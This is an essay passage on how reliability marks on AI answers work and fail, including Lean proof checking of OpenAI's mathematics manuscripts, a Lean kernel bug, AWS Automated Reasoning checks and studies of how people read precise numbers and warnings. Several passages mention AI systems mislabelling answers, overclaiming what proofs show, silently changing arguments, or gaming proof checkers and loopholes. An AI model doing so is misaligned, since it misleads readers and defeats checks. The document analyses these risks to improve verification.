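Sensible, a service that extracts data from documents, takes the opposite approach and asks the model to label its own answers. Its *Qualifying LLM accuracy* gives the example of a document that lists subtotals of 15 and 30 dollars but no grand total. If a user asks for the total, the model can return 45 with the label "inferred answer", meaning that it worked out the answer rather than finding it in the document.

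This label describes the basis of the answer, not how far off it might be, since 45 is exactly right if the two subtotals are complete. PCN could not verify the 45 because no stored claim contains it. With Sensible's label, the user can at least see why the number isn't in the document and check it by adding the two subtotals.

Sensible's other labels let the model report that it found several possible answers, that its answer may be incomplete, or that the question was ambiguous. Another label, "confident answer", can overlap with "inferred answer", because a model could be entirely confident that 15 and 30 make 45. A user who saw only "confident answer" would not learn that the total was missing from the document.

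The main weakness is that the labels are only as reliable as the model. Sensible warns that models can report them inaccurately, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku inaccurately described how it had added 36 and 59. The service returns "unknown signal" if the model gives a label that isn't on the list, but this doesn't catch false labels that are on the list.

A program could check some of these labels. If a model labeled 45 as a figure it had found in the document, a text search would show that the document did not contain it. If the model also listed the two subtotals it had used, the program could find them in the document and repeat the addition. The search alone would not catch every mistake, because 45 might appear elsewhere in the document, perhaps as a quantity or part of an address.

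## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and their Lean proofs

A mathematical proof contains its own evidence, so a program can check the whole argument, whereas Proof-Carrying Numbers can only compare a figure, such as an economic growth rate, with a stored record. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, and about 45% of them came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. "Checked in Lean" is a much stronger mark than a confidence score, but it applies only to the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper.

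### A theorem in one line

A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives a very short example:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The name is `one_plus_one`, the statement is 1 + 1 = 2, and the proof is what follows the `:=` sign. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which means that both sides work out to the same value. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, computes both sides, gets 2 each time and accepts the proof. It would reject the same proof if the statement were 1 + 1 = 3.

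The same proof works for 48,273 × 6,917 = 333,904,341 but fails for the guess, 333,914,341. The kernel rejects the proof however close the wrong answer is, and it assigns no probability to its verdict.

Longer proofs can run to millions of lines, but every step must still follow by fixed rules from definitions, a few basic assumptions called axioms, or something already proved. Lean's check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so a language model can guess any number of times. Repeated attempts make Aletheia's informal check less safe, but they don't weaken Lean's unless the kernel has a bug.

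A programmer who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* explains. Lean then treats the statement as an assumption. If a later theorem relies on that statement, a command that lists the theorem's axioms will reveal the gap. The mark therefore carries over to results that depend on the unfinished proof, as Scheme's inexact label carries over to results computed from inexact numbers.

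### Three withdrawn papers

The October manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems. OpenAI announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, where it offered Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of some of the papers, quotes a note in the release warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code.

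This is very weak evidence that the Lean mark works. The three papers shared one error, and because about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, a single random error had about a 55% chance of falling in that group. Three independent errors would all have fallen there with a probability of about 17%. Six independent errors there would have been stronger evidence, because the probability of that is only about 3%.

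Other corrections could provide a better test. By 10 October, 14 more proofs had needed repairs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) consider this normal for research at this level in *On mass-produced math*. The test would require knowing how many of the 14 had Lean code and whether the repairs affected the mathematics or only the writing. Even then, OpenAI may have translated the easier arguments into Lean first, and those would have contained fewer errors anyway. The main reason to trust a Lean proof is the way the kernel checks it, and three withdrawals add almost no further evidence.

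### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

Some mathematicians took the Lean code as proof that the papers were correct, and others thought it meant little because Lean had recently had a serious bug. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, rejected both views in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He set out four questions to ask before relying on Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it.

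| Question | How the answer could be no |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal statement? | The code proves only a lesser result from the paper |
| Does the code compile? | It works only with an older version of Lean |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | It relies on an unfinished proof or an extra assumption |
| Is the code free of tricks that exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | The kernel accepts a proof of something false |

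For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had answered all four questions by mid-November. Buzzard had no reason to think that any of them would fail.

To show how a statement can go wrong, he wrote a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, just as it would accept 1 + 1 = 3, but will not accept any proof of it.

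A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because nobody can prove a false statement, so the mistake tends to come to light. Suppose somebody added to Fermat's Last Theorem the condition that c is smaller than a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ can't equal cⁿ, and a beginner could prove the theorem in a few lines. Lean would accept the proof, and the file could still be called `FermatsLastTheorem`.

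An expert in Lean can usually compare a statement with the paper fairly easily. But the statement may depend on long definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, whose contents human experts check carefully. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

The Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups by the company Axiom has the same difficulty. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 sporadic groups that fit no general pattern. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the essential definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement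 is right.

That makes sense for a theorem of this form, though it may sound circular. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove. But a definition that was too loose could add extra groups to the list, which would leave the statement true but weaker than the theorem mathematicians know.

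### What the Lean badge covers

The mismatch is much easier to see in some of OpenAI's papers, where the Lean code doesn't state the main theorem at all. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases among the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, or 13%. In some of them, the code proves intermediate results. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases stated the main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the code was incomplete.

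One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The corollary is impressive in its own right, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would probably assume that the computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

The *OpenAI Math Collection* index makes this mistake easier because it puts a "Lean" badge on families of related papers, not on individual theorems. Its 40 families in theoretical computer science contain 73 papers. The badge correctly indicates that the release includes some Lean code for the family, but readers have to find out for themselves which claims the code proves. A label such as "Lean: Corollary 5.4 only" would be almost as short and much more informative.

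A correct Lean proof can still be described inaccurately. The website Artificial Wasteland, whose pages are written by a language model, applied Buzzard's four questions to its own 26 Lean files. *The Footprint Moved*, published on the site, reports that six kernels accepted all 26 files, but that 13 sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved and another 20 discrepancies had not yet been addressed. In most of those 20, a file proved something about its own simplified definition and the page described it as a fact about the real thing.

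Artificial Wasteland also found that Lean proofs can stop working as the language changes. Two of the 26 files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, although nobody had altered them. Their theorems were still true, but a reader who tried to check them would have seen errors. A mark on a Lean proof should therefore include the version of Lean that accepted it.

Compiling can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In principle anybody can repeat a Lean check, but for a proof this large, most readers have to rely on somebody else's report. They also need to know that the check included the file with the main theorem. The Lean community's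 *Did you prove it?* tells people to confirm this, because the build, which compiles the project, can succeed without that file.

### A correct theorem with an unchecked paper

Lean code can prove exactly the right theorem without confirming the written argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", or break down after a finite time. The paper reports that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

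This can happen because an AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds as soon as the kernel accepts the result. If the written argument has a gap, the system may fill it or use a different argument, and it doesn't have to report the change. Bastounis and colleagues contrast this with a faithful translation, which would have to preserve the meaning of every definition, statement and argument.

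A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs the Lean statement to match the paper's, even if the proofs differ. But mathematicians also reuse parts of papers. If a lemma in the paper is false and the Lean proof avoids it, the main theorem is still true, but another mathematician who relies on the lemma, thinking that Lean has checked the paper, could reach a false conclusion.

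Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can solve the halting problem in general, so no software can faithfully translate every possible text. This doesn't prevent an expert from checking one particular statement, which Buzzard considers easy in most cases.

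Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that mathematicians gain knowledge by attacking a claim until they have convinced themselves that it holds, and that a certificate is a poor substitute for this. He is right that a certificate doesn't explain why a theorem is true. But a reader who only needs to know whether an answer is exact doesn't need the explanation. This authority is also unusually open to challenge, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

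### One exotic sphere or infinitely many

In December 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of spaces. The surface of an ordinary ball is a two-dimensional sphere because two coordinates fix a position on it, while a four-dimensional sphere needs four. The conjecture was that any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere, meaning it can be continuously deformed into that sphere, also matches it smoothly, without any kinks in the correspondence. A counterexample is called an exotic sphere, and one is enough to refute the conjecture.

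OpenAI published six papers on the subject with a Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers go much further than the proof.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The conjecture is false, so at least one exotic sphere exists | Lean proof |
| The lead paper's method can detect exotic spheres | Written proof |
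| There are infinitely many exotic spheres | Written proof |
| A geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant has a certain exact value | Written proof |

The Lean code also takes a different route from the lead paper, which uses Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots, to distinguish exotic spheres from the standard one. The Lean proof instead counts monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics. Kim Morrison, who helped to develop the knot-based approach, was delighted by the result but noted in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) that nobody had yet proved the knot-based part in Lean, joking, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison also started a project to write the missing Lean proof and invited people to set their AI systems to work on it.

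OpenAI marked the release cautiously. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI did not run Lean or its stricter checking tool when it added the files to its public collection. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) points out that a file in the release gives the review status as "unchecked". A separate public build then confirmed that Lean accepts the proof, with only the standard axioms and no unfinished steps. This covers the first row of the table. Mathematicians still have to read the papers, about 465 pages, to judge the other three rows.

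### From the blue tick to the comparator

Lean's developers recommend different checks depending on how much a reader trusts the proof's author. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to trick the reader or the software. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is a sensible precaution, because a model trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit a loophole as readily as to do the mathematics.

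| Check | What it adds | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double tick in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | That the files it relies on are complete and sound |
| List of axioms | Finds unfinished proofs and extra assumptions, including those in other files | That the authors of those files are honest |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | That nobody has made a sophisticated attempt to cheat |
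| Comparator with several kernels | Compares the statement with a trusted copy and tests the proof in isolation | That the trusted copy is right and the checkers don't all share a bug |

A blue double tick appears beside each finished theorem as somebody works, and this is enough for everyday use. But a theorem gets the tick even if it relies on another theorem whose proof is only `sorry`, so a person could "prove" a famous conjecture in one line by citing an unfinished file that assumes it. Readers can detect this by checking the list of axioms the proof depends on. An ordinary proof should use none beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

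The comparator, the strictest of these tools, requires two files. Somebody the reader trusts writes a challenge file, which contains the statement of the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The person or AI system that claims to have a proof then supplies a solution file. As Lean's *Comparator* describes, the tool takes these steps:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the submitted code can do little damage.
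2. It confirms that the two statements are identical, along with every definition they use, so the solution can't quietly change what a word means.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It runs the proof through the kernel again, and through other kernels if the reader asks for them.

Lean originally developed the comparator for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs, where an entrant could gain from a fake one.

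The comparator settles Buzzard's third question and much of his fourth, but it can't settle the first, because it will confirm a proof of the wrong statement if that statement is in the challenge file. In the Lean code for the paper on Lech's conjecture, the challenge file's main theorem is Corollary 5.4, so passing the comparator's test would prove the corollary and leave the conjecture unchecked. Whoever writes the challenge file controls what the check establishes, as does whoever sets the matching rule in Proof-Carrying Numbers.

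Some challenges also leave part of the answer blank, which makes them easy to game. For example, a challenge might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, is true or false by having the solver supply a statement and prove that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can supply the hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Every kernel will accept this valid proof. Lean's developers therefore advise an additional check, by a person if necessary, whenever the solver fills in a definition.

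### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel is also a program, and in July 2026 it turned out to have a serious flaw. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry` and that the kernel accepted. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

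Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released a corrected version the same day.

The flaw allowed a proof of any statement, which is as bad as a flaw in a proof checker can be. The comparator did not protect against it, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). Nanoda, an independently written kernel, did not have this flaw but had recently had an unrelated one. Using two kernels greatly reduces the risk of accepting a false proof but does not eliminate it.

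Lean's developers responded by promising more testing and more independent kernels. The current version comes with several kernels, including one with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The developers also support a public site where anyone can submit a kernel. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one is wrong, so disagreements can expose bugs "that neither would catch alone" (Lean, 2026).

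Like the rounding fault in sanand0's answer key, the flaw had a single cause that people could find and remove. They could then run old proofs through the corrected kernel to see whether any had depended on the flaw. However, a false proof of an obscure lemma attracts less attention than a false disproof of a famous conjecture, so it could have gone unnoticed for much longer, particularly in a release of hundreds of papers.

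### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Some companies now apply formal verification to ordinary chatbot answers. Amazon Web Services offers a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests answers against a company's own rules. It released a preview in late 2024 and made the tool generally available in August 2025.

A company starts with a document in ordinary language, such as a returns policy or hospital guidelines, and the tool turns it into a list of logical rules, which AWS calls a policy. When a chatbot answers a question, the tool also has to translate the answer into logical form, and a program then checks whether the answer is consistent with the rules. In the preview version, the result was one of three labels, according to *Minimize generative AI hallucinations with Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning checks* (2025).

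Suppose that a shop's policy is "Customers can return unopened items within 30 days." The labels might apply as follows.

| Chatbot's answer | Label |
|---|---|
| "You bought the headphones 10 days ago and haven't opened them, so you can return them." | Valid |
| "You bought the headphones 40 days ago and haven't opened them, so you can return them." | Invalid |
| "We can gift-wrap your headphones for free." | No Data |

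The No Data label is useful because it separates answers that break a rule from answers that the rules don't cover. The World Bank chatbot's Unverified badge may not make that distinction. *Build reliable AI systems with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock* (2025) reports that the later version of Amazon's tool has seven kinds of result, and AWS advertises that the tool also helps detect ambiguous answers.

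Even when the logical step is exact, the translation into logic can't be. "Within 30 days" might mean 30 days from the order or from delivery. If a customer ordered headphones 32 days ago and received them 28 days ago, "You can return them" is Invalid under the first reading and Valid under the second. "Unopened" is also ambiguous if the customer has opened the shipping carton but not the box inside it. The program will reason correctly from either reading, but no calculation can determine which one the shop meant.

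Companies can reduce these errors by writing sample questions and answers, checking which labels come back, and correcting the policy where a label is wrong. In November 2025, AWS added a feature that generates such tests automatically (*Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025). Like a calibration set, these tests provide evidence that can put a limit on the likely error rate for similar answers, but they can't guarantee that any particular label is correct.

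*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS, 2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and, in the same sentence, "provable assurance", which is hard to reconcile with a figure below 100%. If the logical step is sound, the remaining errors must come from elsewhere, most likely the translation.

The figure also doesn't show what a customer most needs to know, which is how often an answer labeled Valid is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. Read literally, 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses means that 891 of the 900 are labeled Valid. It doesn't determine how many of the 100 wrong answers also get that label. There could be none, but if there are 20, then 20 of the 911 answers labeled Valid are wrong, or about one in 46. "Up to" also suggests that 99% was the best result, not a typical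 one.

Translation is a smaller problem for a Lean theorem because an expert can compare its statement with the paper once, and everyone can then rely on that comparison. A chatbot gives every customer a new answer that needs its own translation, and nobody can check all of these translations before the customers read them.

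## How people read precise numbers and reliability marks

A check mark, a Lean badge or a label such as "Valid" helps only if people notice it and understand what it covers. Different experiments measure trust (how reliable people say a number or adviser is), reliance (whether they act on the advice) or accuracy (whether they end up with the right answer). A label can increase trust and reliance without improving accuracy, so the fact that people like a label doesn't show that it helps them.

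### Extra digits as a sign of confidence

In 2014, the psychologists Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer reported two experiments on how people judge advisers who give precise numbers, both described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In the first, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers had two decimal places, such as 20.85 miles, and others were whole numbers, such as 21 miles. Volunteers judged the people who gave more digits to be more confident.

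The second experiment was a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants guess prices with help from the audience. Some audience members suggested round prices such as $60, and others suggested prices such as $63. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* explains that volunteers then chose who would advise them in later rounds, and they preferred the more precise advisers. This choice measured reliance, and it doesn't show that following the precise advisers made anyone more accurate. Neither account gives the size of the effect.

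The preference is reasonable when the advisers are people. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates tended to be more accurate when given to more significant figures, and that the number of figures provided information that people's stated confidence did not. Somebody who vaguely remembers a distance will usually say "about 20 miles", because inventing decimals would feel dishonest.

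A language model can produce extra digits as easily as round numbers, so precision is a much less reliable sign of expertise in its answers than in a person's. ChatGPT gave Yona and colleagues three wrong birth dates for one economist, and any of them would probably have sounded more expert than the correct year alone.

Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, studied the same cue in AI recommendations and found that consumers responded better to more precise numbers. They measured consumers' trust and acceptance, which can rise even if the extra digits are invented. False precision misleads readers, and it may also make a product more popular, so a company that chooses its models by customer ratings could accidentally encourage it.

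*Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (2011) found that people believed estimates of their risk more, and remembered them better, when the estimates were whole numbers than when they had decimals. The "congruence principle" of David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten, described in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, may explain this. They proposed that the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of the thing it describes, and that a communicator loses credibility by giving an exact prediction of something nobody can calculate. For example, few people would believe that a website can calculate their chance of an illness to a tenth of a percent.

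This skepticism protects readers only if they know how precisely anyone could know the figure. Most people wouldn't know whether a company could count last quarter's sales to the dollar. Oppenheimer told InvestmentNews that people may become more skeptical of an adviser who is confident and wrong, but they first have to discover the mistake.

### Round numbers and memory

People find precise numbers hard to remember, even when the numbers are correct. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* (2021) describes competing predictions, because precise numbers suggest confidence but round ones are easier to process.

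Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein tested whether rounding could give readers a more accurate idea of the true value in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (2022). They had 1,047 people read three short news articles containing six important numbers. About half saw the precise figures, and the rest saw them rounded to one digit followed by zeros. For example, one article reported that the University of California had offered places to 28,752 of 41,282 transfer applicants, which became 30,000 of 40,000 in the rounded version.

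The readers then had to recall the numbers and use them to estimate quantities such as the percentage of applicants who received an offer. The researchers counted an answer as approximately correct if it was within 10% of the value calculated from the precise figures, even for readers who had seen only the rounded ones.

| | Saw precise numbers | Saw rounded numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled numbers within 10% | 49% | 68% |
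| Estimates within 10% | 27% | 60% |
| Median time to recall all the numbers | 70 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Median time to make all the estimates | 47 seconds | 44 seconds |

Readers of precise numbers made more large errors as well as more small ones. Some of the largest came from getting the number of digits wrong, such as recalling 40,108 as 4,000 or 400,000. These readers were also worse at the arithmetic. Their estimates were 40 to 55 percentage points less likely to match the numbers they had recalled.

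The researchers chose figures that stayed within 10% of their original values when rounded, so the experiment tested rounding under favorable conditions. Rounding to one digit can cause much larger errors. For example, it turns 14,900 into 10,000, which is a third too low. Keeping two digits limits the error to about 5% and is closer to what people want. In a survey of 72 people, about 80% accepted two or three digits before the zeros when large numbers used words such as "million". A second survey, of 215 people, showed all the zeros, and respondents wanted more digits in longer numbers. For numbers in the billions, they wanted rounding to the nearest million on average, compared with the nearest 100 million in the first survey.

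These results are about reading the news. Someone copying a figure into a budget needs every digit, and Nguyen and colleagues do not recommend heavy rounding for detailed accounting. An AI system could serve both readers by writing "about 41,000" in its answer and keeping 41,282 available for anyone who needs it.

Nguyen and colleagues also tell the story of an expedition that measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet but reported 29,002 so that nobody would think the figure was rounded. A label that people understood to mean "exact" would have made the two extra feet unnecessary.

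### Ranges, trust and reliance

There is some evidence that users trust a system less when it admits uncertainty, though the effect seems small. In one experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), about 1,120 people read a short text containing a number. Some versions also expressed uncertainty about the number, either in figures or in words. Readers noticed the difference, and the version they saw accounted for about 20% of the variation in how uncertain they judged the number to be.

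A later study in several countries, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), found that expressing uncertainty made people rate a number as slightly less trustworthy. Verbal statements of uncertainty lowered ratings more than numerical ranges did, with standardized effects of −0.19 and −0.11. An AI system that has to express doubt may therefore lose less trust by giving a range, such as "between 4,750 and 4,850", than by saying in words that the figure is uncertain.

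People's reliance on advice can move in the opposite direction from these ratings. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, who had a financial incentive to choose well between their own forecast and an adviser's. Some advisers gave only a number, while others added a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the truth with a stated probability. In all but one study, people were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

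This is encouraging when the ranges are accurate, but a range could also make bad advice more persuasive. The language models Epstein and colleagues tested gave ranges that were much too narrow, so a reader who trusted the models more for giving a range would be misled.

### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

Misleading confidence labels can cancel out most of the benefit of AI advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People first answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI system's answer, labeled as high, moderate or slight confidence, and could change their own. The AI system was a script that gave the right answer to half of the puzzles.

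The researchers called a puzzle's label calibrated if it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. This is closer to discrimination than to calibration in the usual sense. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, and seven had labels that showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five had labels that showed moderate confidence.

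| | Labels that pointed the right way | Labels that pointed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 percentage points | +2 percentage points |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice, compared with keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, compared with correcting it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The last two rows are odds ratios, and a ratio above 1 means the mistake was more common than the good decision. People were more willing to abandon a right answer when the system gave a wrong one with high confidence, but they still usually kept it. The 6.29 is more striking because it means that people who started with a wrong answer usually kept it when the system gave the right answer with low confidence.

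Needless doubt can therefore also do harm. If a chatbot adds "this may be wrong" to the result of a multiplication it did with a tool, some readers will discard an exact answer in favor of their own guess. A disclaimer on every answer could lead people to reject correct ones in the same way, unless they have learned to ignore it.

People rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 4. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Whether the label pointed the right way mattered much less, with averages of 2.21 and 2.09. A developer who relied on such ratings would mainly learn that users like confident answers.

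The 20-point gain may not carry over to a real product. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves. The labels also pointed the right way only slightly more often than the wrong way, and over months of use people might learn to ignore such a system.

### Red highlights in AI search

A warning is more useful if it leads people to check the answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length.

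In a first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool based on a language model. The last choice included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, because it gave the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that choice, 47% of the people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. Yet the two groups rated their tools as about equally reliable.

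In the second experiment, 120 people used a language model, and the researchers varied only the coloring of the measurements in its answers. A measurement was red if the model had given its digits a probability of 50% or less. The table shows the results for the last of three choices, where the model's first answer was likely to be wrong.

| Display | Chose the right car | Average reliability rating, out of 5 |
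|---|---|---|
| No coloring | 26% | 4.1 |
| Red for low probability | 53% | 3.8 |
| Red for low probability, green for the rest | 58% | 4.0 |

The highlights at least doubled accuracy on the hard choice and had little effect on the two easier ones. The differences in the reliability ratings were not statistically significant, so a survey of users' trust might not have shown the benefit.

The red figures helped mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who saw highlights and began by asking the model to compare both cars at once, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second choice and 15 of 31 did so on the third. Of the 19 people without highlights who began the same way, only 2 followed up on either choice.

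Asking again was an unusually good check in this experiment because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one in the last task. A second question was therefore likely to get the right figure, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake. The researchers had also chosen a case in which the wrong figure was likely to have a low probability and turn red. A confident error would have stayed unmarked or even turned green. The models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, are now very old, but the finding that people check a figure when something draws their attention to it probably doesn't depend on the model.

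### What a missing label implies

If a system highlights only its doubtful figures, readers may take the others as confirmed. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made readers more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. Readers can't tell whether a headline has no warning because fact-checkers found it to be true or because nobody checked it.

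When fact-checkers put warnings on some false headlines, it is reasonable to trust the headlines without warnings more. Suppose that 50 out of 100 headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine half of the true ones and half of the false ones without making mistakes. They will put warnings on 25 false headlines. Of the 75 headlines without a warning, 50 are true, so the chance that a headline without a warning is true rises from 50% to 67%.

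| Labels in use | Chance that an unlabeled headline is true |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Warnings on headlines found to be false | 67% |
| "Verified" on headlines found to be true | 33% |
| Both | 50% |

David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the effect is "perfectly rational". But it still makes false headlines that nobody has checked seem more believable.

In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some people, half of the false headlines had a note that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the notes lowered the average rating of the disputed headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 and raised the average for the other false headlines from 0.220 to 0.229. Both effects are small, perhaps because many people didn't notice the notes.

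The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. One group saw the headlines unmarked, another saw a large red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false ones, and a third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on three quarters of the true ones.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
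| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

With only warning stamps in use, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. Although the researchers had told people what a missing stamp meant, 38.3% of those who saw only warnings thought someone had checked and verified the unstamped headlines. This fell to 16.0% when both stamps were in use.

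Warnings can do more harm than good if they cover too few of the false headlines. If only 20% had a stamp, the figures in the table imply that people would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the rest, or 32.2% overall, which is more than the 29.8% with no stamps at all. To break even, a little under a third of the false headlines would need a stamp. Pennycook and colleagues note that the effect might be weaker if people knew fact-checkers had examined very few headlines.

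Likewise, a chatbot that hedges some of its figures may make the others look checked, even if it was equally unsure of them. Marking only the answers that have passed a check, as the "Verified" row of the first table suggests, is safer because unmarked answers then deserve less trust. The Verified mark in Proof-Carrying Numbers should work this way. But no group in the experiments saw only "TRUE" stamps, and the experiments tested how those stamps affected sharing, not belief.

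Readers would also have to know that the system uses marks, which someone looking at a single figure in a screenshot may not. And they would have to be willing to use an unmarked answer when appropriate. In the experiment, "TRUE" stamps made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp, and readers of AI answers might likewise dismiss correct figures that no program could check.

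### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Few people seem to compensate with their own caution when an AI system gives a wrong answer without a reliability mark. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so that reliance on it could not be explained as sensible trust in a good source.

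| Experiment | People | Money at stake? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

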